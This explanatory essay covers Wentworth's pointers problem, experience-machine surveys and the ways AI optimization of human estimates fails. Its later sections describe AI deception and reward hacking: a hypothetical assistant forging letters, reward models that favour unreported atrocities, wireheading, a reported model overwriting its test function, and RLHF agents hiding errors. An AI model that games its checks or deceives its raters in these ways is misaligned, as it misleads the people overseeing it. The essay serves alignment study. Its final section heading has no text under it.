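# Human values as functions of hidden variables in people's models of the world

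## What does it mean to say that values are about hidden variables?

The hidden-variable account of values holds that the things people care about are variables in their models of the world, and that people infer most of these variables and never observe them. People care about friends, forests, their own health and the happiness of people they have never met, but they don't sense any of these directly. The eyes receive light and the ears receive vibration, and from these the mind infers that a friend is sitting across the table and looks tired. John Wentworth stated the account mathematically in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) for researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. The account draws on statistics, decision theory and the study of causation.

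### World models and hidden variables

A world model is the internal picture a mind uses to predict what it will observe and what its actions will do. Machine-learning researchers use the term loosely, and Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that it covers video generators, learned simulators and much else. Zhu defines a world model broadly as anything learned that captures enough of how an environment is laid out, or how it changes, to help an agent understand it, predict it or act in it. In Zhu's formal setting, the environment has a state $s_t$ at each moment $t$, and the agent receives an observation $o_t$, which may reveal only part of that state. The agent takes an action $a_t$, the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on $s_t$ and $a_t$, and the agent receives another observation. The agent has to infer any part of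 the state it doesn't observe from its history of observations and actions.

An observable is a variable whose value a mind receives directly, such as the signal from its eyes or a camera. A latent variable, or hidden variable, is a variable in the world model whose value the mind can only infer. Latent variables are part of the model and are distinct from the state of the environment. In a good model they track parts of that state, but the definitions don't guarantee this.

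Take a small case. Ana has a friend who has moved abroad, and she cares whether the friend is happy. Call that variable $H$, with the value 1 if the friend is happy and 0 if not. Ana cannot observe $H$. She sees only the friend's letters, $L$, which are either cheerful or gloomy. Suppose she thinks, before any letter comes, that the friend is happy with probability 0.7. She also thinks that a happy friend writes cheerfully nine times in ten, and that an unhappy one puts on a brave face and writes cheerfully four times in ten. When a cheerful letter arrives, the rule for updating probabilities (Bayes' rule) gives

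$$P(H=1 \mid \text{cheerful}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4} = 0.84.$$

The figure 0.84 is Ana's estimate. The actual value of $H$ is 0 or 1, and she may never learn which.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough across a varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never randomizes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions.

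In the argument, an outsider offers the agent something like a bet to learn the probability $p$ that a certain action in a certain state leads to some result. The outsider gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can open with one move and then get the result at most $k$ times in $n$ tries, or open with a different move and get the result more than $k$ times. A nearly optimal agent will favor the opening that is more likely to succeed. As the outsider raises $k$ from zero, the agent switches openings somewhere near $k = np$, so the outsider can estimate $p$ from the switching point, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This method recovers a table of probabilities, but two agents could agree on every entry and still explain the regularities with different latent variables. The theorems therefore support the claim that capable agents have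 world models, but don't establish what those models contain.

### An agent that values what it cannot see

Wentworth's setup needs two more tools. The first is the causal diagram, in which arrows run from direct causes to their effects and no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Such a diagram helps most when someone intervenes to set a variable directly. If a cook pours kerosene on the grill and lights it with a match, the flame no longer depends on the igniter or the gas. The flame still determines how well the meat cooks, and the gas level doesn't change. An intervention that sets the flame to low is usually written $do(\text{flame} = \text{low})$. Ana's diagram has a single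 arrow, from $H$ to $L$.

The second tool is the utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each way things could be, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is given the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of choosing whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, and leaving it yields $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$, so the walker should take it. The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. If the three numbers were 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would be ranked the same way, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared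 with 4.

Wentworth puts these together. The agent, a theoretical stand-in for a person, has a world model in the form of a causal diagram over variables $X$. It chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

$$E[\,u(X) \mid do(a)\,],$$

the expected utility of the world as its own model describes it, given that it intervenes to perform $a$. The agent reasons perfectly, and a clean boundary separates it from its surroundings. People are not like this, of course, but the idealization is useful because nobody can blame human muddle for a difficulty that a flawless reasoner also faces.

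The most important assumption is that the inputs to $u$ are mostly latent. A person's world model contains trees, cars and other people, and very few raw photon counts. Describing the world in terms of physics would not change this, because atoms are latent variables too. Wentworth points out that even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of the tree.

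In Ana's case, the best choice depends on which variable goes into the utility function. Suppose her utility is 1 if $H=1$ and 0 otherwise, and she has three options: do nothing, send a parcel that raises the friend's chance of happiness from 0.7 to 0.8, or pay someone to replace whatever the friend writes with a cheerful forgery. A second agent has the same beliefs and options but assigns a utility of 1 to a cheerful letter and 0 to a gloomy one.

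| Option | Expected utility if the input is $H$ | Expected utility if the input is $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Send the parcel | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Forge the letter | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Seeing a cheerful letter would raise Ana's estimate to 0.84, but forcing the letter to be cheerful cuts the arrow from $H$ to $L$ and doesn't affect her friend. So Ana sends the parcel, while the second agent forges the letter. A helper that aimed only to raise Ana's confidence, without telling her how it did so, might also forge the letter.

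### Valuing a stranger without thinking of one

Ana presumably also cares, at least a little, about people she has never heard of. If her values are a function of everything in her world model, she seems to need an impossibly large model and an impossibly long calculation.

Wentworth's answer borrows an idea from programming called lazy evaluation. A few lines of code can define an infinite list if the computer works out each entry only when it is needed. A world model can likewise contain compact rules for generating its parts, such as rules about what towns or people are like, and generate each part only when it is needed to answer a question.

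The utility function can stay mostly unevaluated too, because a choice requires only a comparison. Let $S$ be the happiness of a particular stranger in a town Ana could not name, and suppose that her utility is simply $H + S$. The parcel beats doing nothing by

$$(0.8 - 0.7) + (q - q) = 0.1,$$

where $q$ is the probability that the stranger is happy. The parcel has no effect on the stranger, so $q$ appears on both sides and cancels. Ana can choose correctly without a value for $q$ and without it ever crossing her mind that the stranger exists.

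The cancellation depends on the form of the utility function. If Ana minded inequality, so that her friend's happiness counted for less while the stranger was miserable, then the stranger's condition would change how much the parcel was worth sending, and she would need to estimate $q$. With a plain sum, Ana sends the parcel whether she cares about the stranger a great deal or not at all, so an observer can't learn from this choice how much she cares about the stranger.

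Experiments provide evidence that people build their models piecemeal. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, proposed that a person planning a route starts with almost nothing in mind, imagines the next step, looks ahead for obstacles, and adds an obstacle to the mental picture only after finding it. They tested this against a rival theory in which people choose the simplified picture that best balances usefulness against size. In two of the maze experiments they reanalyzed, most obstacles stayed invisible until a participant moved the mouse over them, so the mouse movements recorded which obstacles each person had looked up. The just-in-time model's predictions correlated with that record at 0.88 and 0.95, against 0.65 and 0.74 for the rival. The two models predicted what people remembered afterwards about equally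 well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93.

This is good support for lazy world models in a setting where only nearby objects matter and a person can check any of them at a glance. It is less direct evidence for lazy values, because Ana cannot check how the stranger is doing, and none of the participants had to care about a wall they never uncovered.

### The pointers problem

So far the account looks comfortable. The trouble comes from two intuitions about values that are each hard to give up.

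Saying that values are about hidden variables means, in part, that they concern the actual state of things. If Ana wants her friend to be happy, she doesn't get what she wants by mistakenly believing that the friend is happy. Observing the friend more can make her belief more accurate, but she could still be wrong, since a grimace can look just like a smile.

The other intuition is that the inputs to values are high-level things, which may not exist. At the finest level now known, physics describes the world in terms of quantum fields, but people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Ana cares about a friend and about happiness, not about molecules for their own sake. Friends and happiness are part of how she divides up the world, and people can be wrong about what the world contains. For example, some people have cared in the same way about the happiness of ghosts.

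The two intuitions are consistent inside Ana's model. There, $H$ has a value, 0.84 is her estimate of the probability that the value is 1, and her utility function takes the value as its input. She can therefore want $H$ to be 1 and consider her own belief about it irrelevant. But $H$ gets its meaning from what she thinks causes it and what she thinks it causes, so the question of whether $H$ equals 1 in the world itself has no answer until someone specifies what in the world $H$ stands for. Wentworth calls talk of "actually satisfying" someone's values outside the model a type error, the programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input.

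This leads to what Wentworth calls the pointers problem, following earlier posts by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. In computing, a pointer is a stored address that leads to data kept elsewhere. The problem is to determine which variables in the environment or in another world model, or which functions of those variables, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, if any do, and to define "correspond" precisely enough that a machine could use it as an objective. To Ana, $H$ feels like a fact about her friend that her thoughts refer to, not like a variable in a model.

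Some latent variables clearly don't refer to anything in the world. For example, people have a concept of a perpetual-motion machine, but almost certainly no such machine exists. Other variables, such as the concept of a tree, seem to refer to something real. Anyone who studies one tree learns something about other trees, so even an alien with a very different world model would have reason to notice the pattern. It is harder to tell whether happiness refers to anything.

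Suppose an AI system is trying to help Ana, and its world model predicts far better than hers. If it works inside her model, where $H$ is well defined, it inherits her mistakes. For example, if the friend has an illness that the food in the parcel makes worse, sending the parcel still looks like the right choice in Ana's model. Her model may be unable to represent some of the AI's possible actions, just as a premodern farmer's world model could not have represented genetic engineering. It is also unclear how to score her model. Accuracy is usually measured by how well a model predicts observations, but what matters here is how well it tracks $H$, which nobody observes.

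Alternatively, the helper could use its own model. That model might track the friend's sleep, hormones, bank balance and choice of words, and predict all of them accurately, without containing any variable that is recognizably $H$. It might contain several rough candidates, such as this week's mood and overall satisfaction with life, which usually but not always rise and fall together. There would then be no definite value to use as the input to Ana's utility function.

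Better engineering of the helper does not remove the dilemma, because designers choose the helper's world model but not Ana's. The helper also cannot directly observe what she means by $H$. It has access only to her behavior, perhaps some of her brain activity, and her imperfect reports of her own thinking. Still, the premise is only that a better model *may* lack the variable. How serious the dilemma is depends on how often this happens, which is an open question.

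Alignment researchers had already met a closely related problem called ontology identification, which is to find what in a learned world model corresponds to a thing named in a goal. (An ontology is the set of kinds of things a world model contains.) Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives the standard example, a machine with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond makes a good test because it seems to have a precise definition, carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Rewarding the machine for pictures of diamonds fails, because it can take over its own camera and feed itself pictures. Suppose instead that its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and write a goal that counts carbon atoms in a model where atoms are the basic objects. If the machine later adopts a model built from protons, neutrons and electrons,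 nothing in the new model is labeled as a carbon atom, so the goal no longer picks anything out. If its design allows only atomic models, it will explain the evidence for nuclear physics by supposing that a vast computer made of atoms is simulating that physics, and it will then try to make diamonds in the imagined world outside the simulation. A person would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, but Arbital gives no formula that would make a machine do the same. Happiness is a harder case than diamond, because chemists can at least define diamond, while Ana could not define her friend's happiness in terms of any physics.

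## Do people care about more than what they observe?

The hidden-variable account assumes that Ana cares about her friend's happiness, not just about the pleasant belief that her friend is happy. A skeptic could reply that Ana only enjoys cheerful letters, and that when she says she wants her friend to be happy, she is describing what makes her feel good. The best-known argument against the skeptic is a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick.

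### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined scientists who could stimulate a person's brain so that the person seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached. Customers choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two (a version he published in 1989 drops these breaks). While in the tank, they don't know they are there and think everything is real. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. Nozick thought that readers would refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that something matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside.

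Nozick suggested several reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind. And many people want to stay open to a reality deeper than anything humans could build. Two more machines could meet some of these objections: a transformation machine that first made its users brave and kind, and a result machine that produced whatever effects its users would have had on the world. Nozick thought something would still be missing, because the machines would be living people's lives for them.

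The argument's original target is hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. It applies equally to any theory on which only mental states are good in themselves for a person. *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* (Hawkins, 2016) calls this family of views experientialism. An experientialist can agree that winning a Nobel Prize improves someone's life, as long as it does so through the winner's experiences. Nozick set aside whether people can know that they aren't already in a machine, and whether life in a machine would be better than a life of torture.

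Refusing the machine doesn't strictly refute any of these theories, because people may be mistaken about what is good for them. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) presents the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Most reasonable people, when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, report that they prefer reality, and the best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake. Nozick's defenders must then argue from what matters to people to what is good for them. The hidden-variable account doesn't need that step, because it only describes what people care about.

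### What people say they would choose

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave each of a group of first-year marketing and philosophy students one of several versions of the scenario. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 preferred reality. But many of them seem not to have accepted its terms. Lorenzo Buscicchi, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey *The Experience Machine*, notes that about a third of those who refused gave reasons that conflicted with the scenario, such as a fear that the machine would break down. When Guido Löhr tested philosophers in 2018, 46 percent of those who chose reality had misimagined the case in some way, compared with 39 percent of laypeople.

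People may also refuse to enter Nozick's machine because they prefer whatever they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. De Brigard (2010) tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* by reversing the scenario. Students imagined being told that their whole life so far had been a computer program, and said whether they wanted to be unplugged. Some were told nothing about their real life, while others were told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, or that they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Only about half of the students given the Monaco version wanted to leave the program, and De Brigard concluded that people were attached to the life they had, virtual or not. If so, their reluctance to enter Nozick's machine would be poor evidence that they value reality.

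The reversed scenario has the opposite bias, because the machine is now the status quo. Weijers tried to remove the bias with a scenario about a stranger named Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his best experiences happened in the machine. Students were asked which life would be best for Boris from now on, ignoring the effects on anyone else, and a small majority chose the machine. Removing distracting details lowered support for reality by 16 percentage points, asking students to choose for a stranger lowered it by another 12, and splitting the stranger's past evenly lowered it by 12 more.

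| Scenario | Respondents | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original (Weijers) | 79 students | 84% |
| Already in a machine, real life not described (De Brigard) | 24 students | 54% |
| Already in a machine, real life in prison (De Brigard) | 24 students | 13% |
| Already in a machine, real life in Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 students | 50% |
| Boris, with more pleasure in the machine (Weijers) | about 80 students | 45% |

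These are small groups of students, and small changes of wording matter. But even taken at face value, the answers about Boris don't show that people are indifferent to reality. Suppose someone judges a life by $P + wR$, where $P$ is the pleasure in it, $R$ is 1 if the life is real and 0 if it is spent in a machine, and $w$ is the weight the person gives to reality. This person will choose reality only if

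$$w > P_{\text{machine}} - P_{\text{real}}.$$

A hedonist has $w = 0$. Someone who sends Boris to the machine, where life is far more enjoyable, may have a $w$ well above zero but smaller than the difference in pleasure. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, makes this point without algebra and adds that De Brigard's results fit it. Many more people chose to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison, as one would expect if they weighed pleasure against reality.

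Basil Smith, another philosopher, offered a different reading of the reversed scenario, in which leaving the machine means losing everyone you know. On his reading, wanting to keep particular people and places is not obviously a bias. Weijers followed this up in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018) with American adults recruited online. In a cleaned-up version of Nozick's case, 42 percent of 140 people said that they should accept a permanent place in the machine. In a second group of 101, who read that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and could no longer be reached, 68 percent accepted. Weijers's talk *There's No Place Like Home* (2019) concludes that people care less about reality than about other people.

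That is a problem for Nozick if he meant that people value reality for its own sake, but much less of a problem for the claim that Ana cares about her friend. If people stay out of the machine largely because of particular people outside it, staying out loses much of its appeal once those people are gone. But the result has other possible explanations. For example, the machine might seem safer or more respectable to people whose family has already plugged in. And most of the second group were willing to settle for simulated relatives when they couldn't have real ones, which suggests that the experience of company also matters a good deal.

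Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill in 2018. According to Buscicchi's survey in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 percent of their participants accepted the machine and 53 percent accepted the pill. A pill is more familiar than a tank, which may explain some of the difference. But the pill also changes only how people feel, so someone who takes it still sees the world as it is and has real friends. Buscicchi therefore regards it as a different thought experiment, about whether feelings should fit their circumstances. If people care about things outside their experience, they should find the pill easier to accept than the machine, so the result doesn't particularly support the skeptic's view.

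K. Inglis, working at a Chinese university in 2021, described to participants a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that supplies constant pleasure without a simulated world. (AI researchers would call this wireheading.) Only 5.3 percent thought it a good future to aim for. They may have been rejecting the boredom they imagined, or judging what is right for everyone rather than what is good for each person, so the low figure is not clear evidence that they care about reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion could explain why people refuse Nozick's machine.

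### Two lives that feel the same

Eden Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, thinks that both sides have misused the thought experiment. Lin proposes comparing two lives with identical experiences, one lived in reality and the other in a machine, and asking whether they are equally good for the people who live them, rather than asking who would plug in. This comparison doesn't require anyone to imagine leaving their current life, so status quo bias should have little effect on the answer. If the real life seems better, the difference can't come from how either life feels. Lin thinks this gives some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't refute it.

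Cosker-Rowland rewrote the story of Boris so that he would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Of these, 73 said that he should choose the real life. Buscicchi considers it a serious flaw that the form had no box for "it makes no difference". Cosker-Rowland answers that participants also had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that the two lives were equally good. Also, people who saw no difference would presumably have split roughly evenly between the two boxes. This defense seems reasonable, although a third box would have been better.

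The other objection is that a person gives up nothing by choosing the real life. Nobody can be completely certain that hedonism is true, so even someone who is 99 percent sure of it should choose the real life, just in case. This is quite a good defense of hedonism but a weak objection to the hidden-variable account, because a person who chooses the real life for this reason is still choosing on the basis of something they could not detect from inside either life. A utility function whose only input was the person's experience would assign both lives the same number.

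When surveys hold pleasure equal, a preference for reality is evidence that $w$ is above zero. Estimating the size of $w$ requires surveys in which people must give up some pleasure to choose reality, and answers to those vary widely.

### The spouse, the missing brother and the spacecraft

A person can live in an illusion without a machine. In 1989 Nozick described a man who is proud of his art, his marriage and his children. He never finds out that the critics and his friends only pretend to admire his work, that his partner has secret affairs, and that his children detest him. Few people would wish such a life on their own children, however pleasant it felt. Readers can judge this case without having to trust an unfamiliar technology or imagine moving from one life to another.

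A hedonist can still say that people care about fidelity only as a means. Affairs tend to come to light and cause misery, and people may carry that lesson over to a story in which the affair stays secret. Matthew Silverstein argued more generally in 2000 that the desire for pleasure shapes all other desires, including the desire for reality. Nozick's reply is that the man enjoys believing that his partner is faithful because he wants a faithful partner. If he didn't care about fidelity, the belief would give him no particular pleasure. Silverstein might be right about how such a desire starts, but a desire that began with pleasure can still be for something else. Similarly, people might work out what they value from what has rewarded them without valuing the reward itself.

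The deceived spouse has also been wronged, which may affect the reader's judgment, whereas a disappearance involves no wrongdoer. Suppose that a woman's brother goes missing in the mountains. She hopes that he is alive, and she also wants to know whether he is. Either wish can be fulfilled without the other. If searchers find his body, she knows what happened, but he is not alive as she hoped. If he is living contentedly abroad under another name and is never found, he is alive as she hoped, but she never learns it.

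Hawkins reports a similar wish. She would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine because she would never learn what became of the people she loves. She thinks that wanting to follow someone's life is part of loving them, and that she would want to know even if knowing were bad for her. She therefore doesn't think her refusal can settle what well-being is, but it is direct evidence of what she values.

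In an example from Wentworth with much lower stakes, someone pays to have their name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If a worker takes the plaque off at the last minute, the customer may never find out, but presumably cares a good deal whether the name is there. Wentworth came to the example from economics, after noticing that contracts and bets work poorly when nobody can tell what happened, even in hindsight. Expected utility can still be calculated in such cases. If having the name aboard is worth $v$ to the customer, and a careful engraver will get it there with probability 0.99 and a careless one with probability 0.6, then it is worth paying up to $0.39v$ more for the careful one, even if the customer never learns whether the name is aboard.

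Many customers would probably refuse a careless engraver who supplied a convincing certificate, even if they could forget having chosen one. If so, they want more than the pleasant thought a skeptic would say they are buying, since the careless engraver could provide that thought just as well. This is only an intuition, and it would be worth testing in a survey.

### From hidden variables to things in the world

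If people care about more than their own experience, it is a short step to the conclusion that they care about latent variables. Something outside Ana's experience can influence her choices only as an inferred variable in her world model. Whether she is in a machine is an extreme case. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{machine} \mid o)}{P(\text{real} \mid o)} = \frac{P(\text{machine})}{P(\text{real})} \times \frac{P(o \mid \text{machine})}{P(o \mid \text{real})},$$

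where $o$ is everything she ever observes. If both lives would produce exactly the same observations, the last fraction equals 1, and a lifetime of evidence leaves her estimate where it started. She can still prefer one answer to the other.

This conclusion holds even if hedonism about well-being is true and only pleasure makes a life go well. Ana does not experience her friend's pleasure, so if she wants her friend to have it, she cares about a latent variable. Several people in the surveys refused the machine out of similar concern for others. One philosopher in Löhr's study wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." Researchers who study well-being treat such answers as failures to follow instructions, because they had asked only about the respondent's own good. But these answers are some of the most useful in the data for learning what people care about.

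This evidence doesn't show whether the variables have referents, meaning things in the world that they stand for. In each story the author tells the reader what is true, such as that the partner is unfaithful or that the plaque is gone. There is little doubt that a name on a metal plate can exist. It is much less certain that the deeper reality Nozick thought many people want to reach exists, but they would have the same reason to refuse the machine if it didn't. Similarly, a widow who believes that her husband's ghost keeps her company might stay out of the tank so as not to leave him, and Weijers would have to count her among the people who chose reality.

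## What goes wrong when an AI optimizes a person's estimate?

If people care about hidden variables themselves, a helpful AI should aim at those variables and not at people's beliefs about them. This is hard because people can usually measure only the beliefs. Developers commonly train AI models on ratings from people, or from programs that stand in for people, and a rating depends on what the rater thinks happened.

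### Forging Ana's letters

Suppose Ana's friend has a harder second year abroad, and Ana now puts the probability that the friend is happy at 0.6. A happy friend still writes cheerfully nine times in ten, but an unhappy one does so only three times in ten. Ana's AI assistant handles her mail, and its designers could give it any of three targets.

One is Ana's estimate after she reads the letter, $P(H=1 \mid \text{letter})$. With the new numbers, Bayes' rule gives 0.82 after a cheerful letter and 0.18 after a gloomy one.

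Another is Ana's expectation given that the assistant takes a particular action, $P(H=1 \mid do(a))$. Her model gives this number before any letter arrives. Finding the friend a better job would raise it to 0.8, but forging cheerful letters would again leave it at 0.6.

The remaining target is $H$ itself. Nobody can look up $H$, so an assistant that aims at it must still use an expectation, but that expectation doesn't have to come from Ana's model. If the assistant knows that the new job is miserable and would cut the friend's chance of happiness to 0.5, concern for $H$ counts against the job, even though Ana's expectation favors it.

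If Ana's model is right and the assistant finds the job without telling her, a cheerful letter arrives with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$. Her estimate will therefore average $0.78 \times 0.82 + 0.22 \times 0.18 = 0.68$.

| What the assistant does | Chance that the friend is happy | Ana's average estimate if she doesn't know | Ana's average estimate if she knows |
|---|---|---|---|
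| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Finds the friend a better job | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Forges cheerful letters | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

An assistant scored by Ana's estimate will therefore forge the letters. Even if its help made the friend certain to be happy, Ana's average estimate would be only 0.75, because happy people sometimes write gloomy letters. The assistant could both find the job and forge the letters, but that scores the same 0.82 as forging alone, so it won't help if helping takes any effort.

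Suspecting every letter doesn't solve the problem. If Ana thinks any letter has an even chance of being a forgery, a cheerful one raises her estimate only to 0.69. But her estimate after honest help now averages 0.57, because she discounts the real cheerful letters too. Knowing which action the assistant took does help. Her average estimate then equals the true chance in every row, so forging a letter doesn't raise it.

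### Ranking worlds and ranking actions

Ana's assistant deceives her deliberately, but Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes a case with a similar result in which nobody intends to deceive anyone. An AI trying to learn what a person wants shows them pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that rarely makes the news. The AI doesn't yet know that people care about genocide, so it doesn't point it out, and the person ranks that world about level with a peaceful one. Other worlds come with pictures of mass graves, probably from news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low.

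The low rankings could mean that the person dislikes genocide or that they dislike seeing it in the news. The second hypothesis fits the data better because it also explains why the unreported genocide didn't affect the rankings. An AI that adopts it will prefer mass killings to go unreported. More pictures of the same kind would only strengthen the mistake, and nobody could examine a whole world instead. Wentworth concedes that this diagnosis assumes there is a real value that the person's estimate can differ from, but that assumption is safe for mass killing.

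The problem gets worse when the AI searches through many worlds. Abram Demski's 2021 follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* discusses "siren worlds", which rank highest because they look good to people, whatever they are really like. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once someone optimizes it. If a person rates equally good plans with independent errors that follow a bell curve, the top-rated of 10 plans will be overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the top-rated of 1,000 by about 3.2.

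An obvious remedy is for the AI to describe the actions it could take and ask people to rank them. This replaces the estimate with the expectation given an action, and it works for Ana, who would rank forgery no higher than doing nothing. But in general it works only if people can foresee what the actions would do, and no one can think through everything involved when an AI runs a company or writes a million lines of code. People also need an accurate model of the world, or they will approve the miserable job. And they need concepts that fit the action, which the premodern farmer would have lacked for genetic engineering.

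Some proposals are meant to supply the missing thinking. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, people answer hard questions with help from AI assistants trained on the assisted answers from earlier rounds. Demski sees these as ways to make human judgment more powerful, and the mismatch of concepts as a separate problem that would remain even if people's values were known exactly.

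### Easy and hard wireheading

An AI can also cheat by interfering with the score. In AI research, wireheading means getting a reward signal directly, without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Demski distinguishes an easy problem, in which the AI wireheads itself, from a hard one, in which it wireheads people.

The easy problem affects agents that maximize a reward signal, such as AIXI, a theoretical learner with unlimited computing power. If such an agent can seize the button that delivers its reward, it will do so and keep pressing it. Daniel Dewey's alternative, the observation-utility maximizer, chooses a plan by scoring predicted futures with its current utility function. When it considers seizing the button, it predicts a future in which it sits pressing a button, and its current utility function gives that future a low score, regardless of the reward the button would later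 deliver.

This design protects whatever utility function the agent has, including a bad one. If the function measures Ana's estimate, the agent won't tamper with its own score, but it will forge her letters. Developers also don't train most language models this way; the models get feedback on what they have already done. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, for solving programming problems, but left it able to overwrite the function that tested its solutions. In every run, the model learned to do this within about 80 to 100 training steps, and it cheated 79 percent of the time in the evaluation.

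The hard problem arises even when an AI has the right goal, which is to learn what people value and then pursue it. People's values can change, so an AI that must act while it is still unsure of them has a reason to push them toward something easy to satisfy. Ana's assistant might persuade her to care about the letters instead of her friend, because it can make the letters cheerful every time. Forgery, by contrast, corrupts her beliefs but leaves her values alone. An AI may be especially prone to such substitutions when its own model lacks the variable that people care about. Demski imagines people who want to eliminate depression and a helper with no concept of it, and warns against the helper settling on the goal of convincing them that depression has been cured.

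### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

The forgery problem has occurred in practice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by evaluating videos of it. Sometimes they approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be grasping the ball.

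Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed this kind of failure mathematically. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of an AI's behavior, a program learns to predict their preferences, and further training steers the AI toward behavior that the program scores highly. Let $s$ be everything that happens in one attempt at a task, and $G(s)$ its real value to the person. The person sees only observations $o(s)$, has a belief $B(s' \mid o)$ about what happened, and judges the attempt by

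$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s').$$

Standard RLHF assumes that the person sees everything, so it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ and uses it as if it were $G$. $J$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are the averages of $G$ and $G_{\text{obs}}$ under a given policy (a rule for choosing actions). The person overestimates an attempt by $E^+ = \max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$ and underestimates it by $E^- = \max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$.

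A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to another policy, if it has a higher average $E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, meaning that people overestimate it more and it looks better to them. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average $E^-$ and a lower $J$, meaning that people underestimate it less but it does a worse job. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. In Ana's case, forgery is deceptive inflation relative to honest help, because it raises the average $E^+$ from 0.07 to 0.33 and $J_{\text{obs}}$ from 0.68 to 0.82.

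The main theorem compares a policy that is best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $J$ with one that is best by $J$ but not by $J_{\text{obs}}$. If what happens fully determines what the person sees, the policy that merely looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. The average error is

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \overline{E^+} - \overline{E^-},$$

where the bars mark averages. The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so the left side is larger for it. On the right, either overestimation must have gone up or underestimation must have gone down. Ana's letters are partly random, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover her, but the same arithmetic applies.

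Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with an AI that installs software while a person reads the log. In one example, the AI can suppress error messages, so when the log doesn't mention a package, the person can't tell whether the AI hid a failure or never tried to install it. A trusting person tends to assume it never tried, so the AI learns to hide errors. In the other, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a distrustful person takes the lack of a message as a sign that the AI skipped the job. The AI then learns to produce long logs that the person would rather not read. In simulations, the level of trust at which the AI changed its behavior matched the theory exactly in the first example and in all but four cases in the second.

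Suspicion does prevent hidden errors here because a blank log looks different from a report of success, whereas it doesn't in Ana's case because a forged letter looks just like a real one. The mismatch also disappears if the person knows the AI's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about its effects, as in the last column of Ana's table, though Lang and colleagues call that unrealistic. Researchers have also proposed modeling evaluators' beliefs to interpret their feedback correctly, and getting the AI to reveal what it knows, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge.

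### Models that learned to persuade

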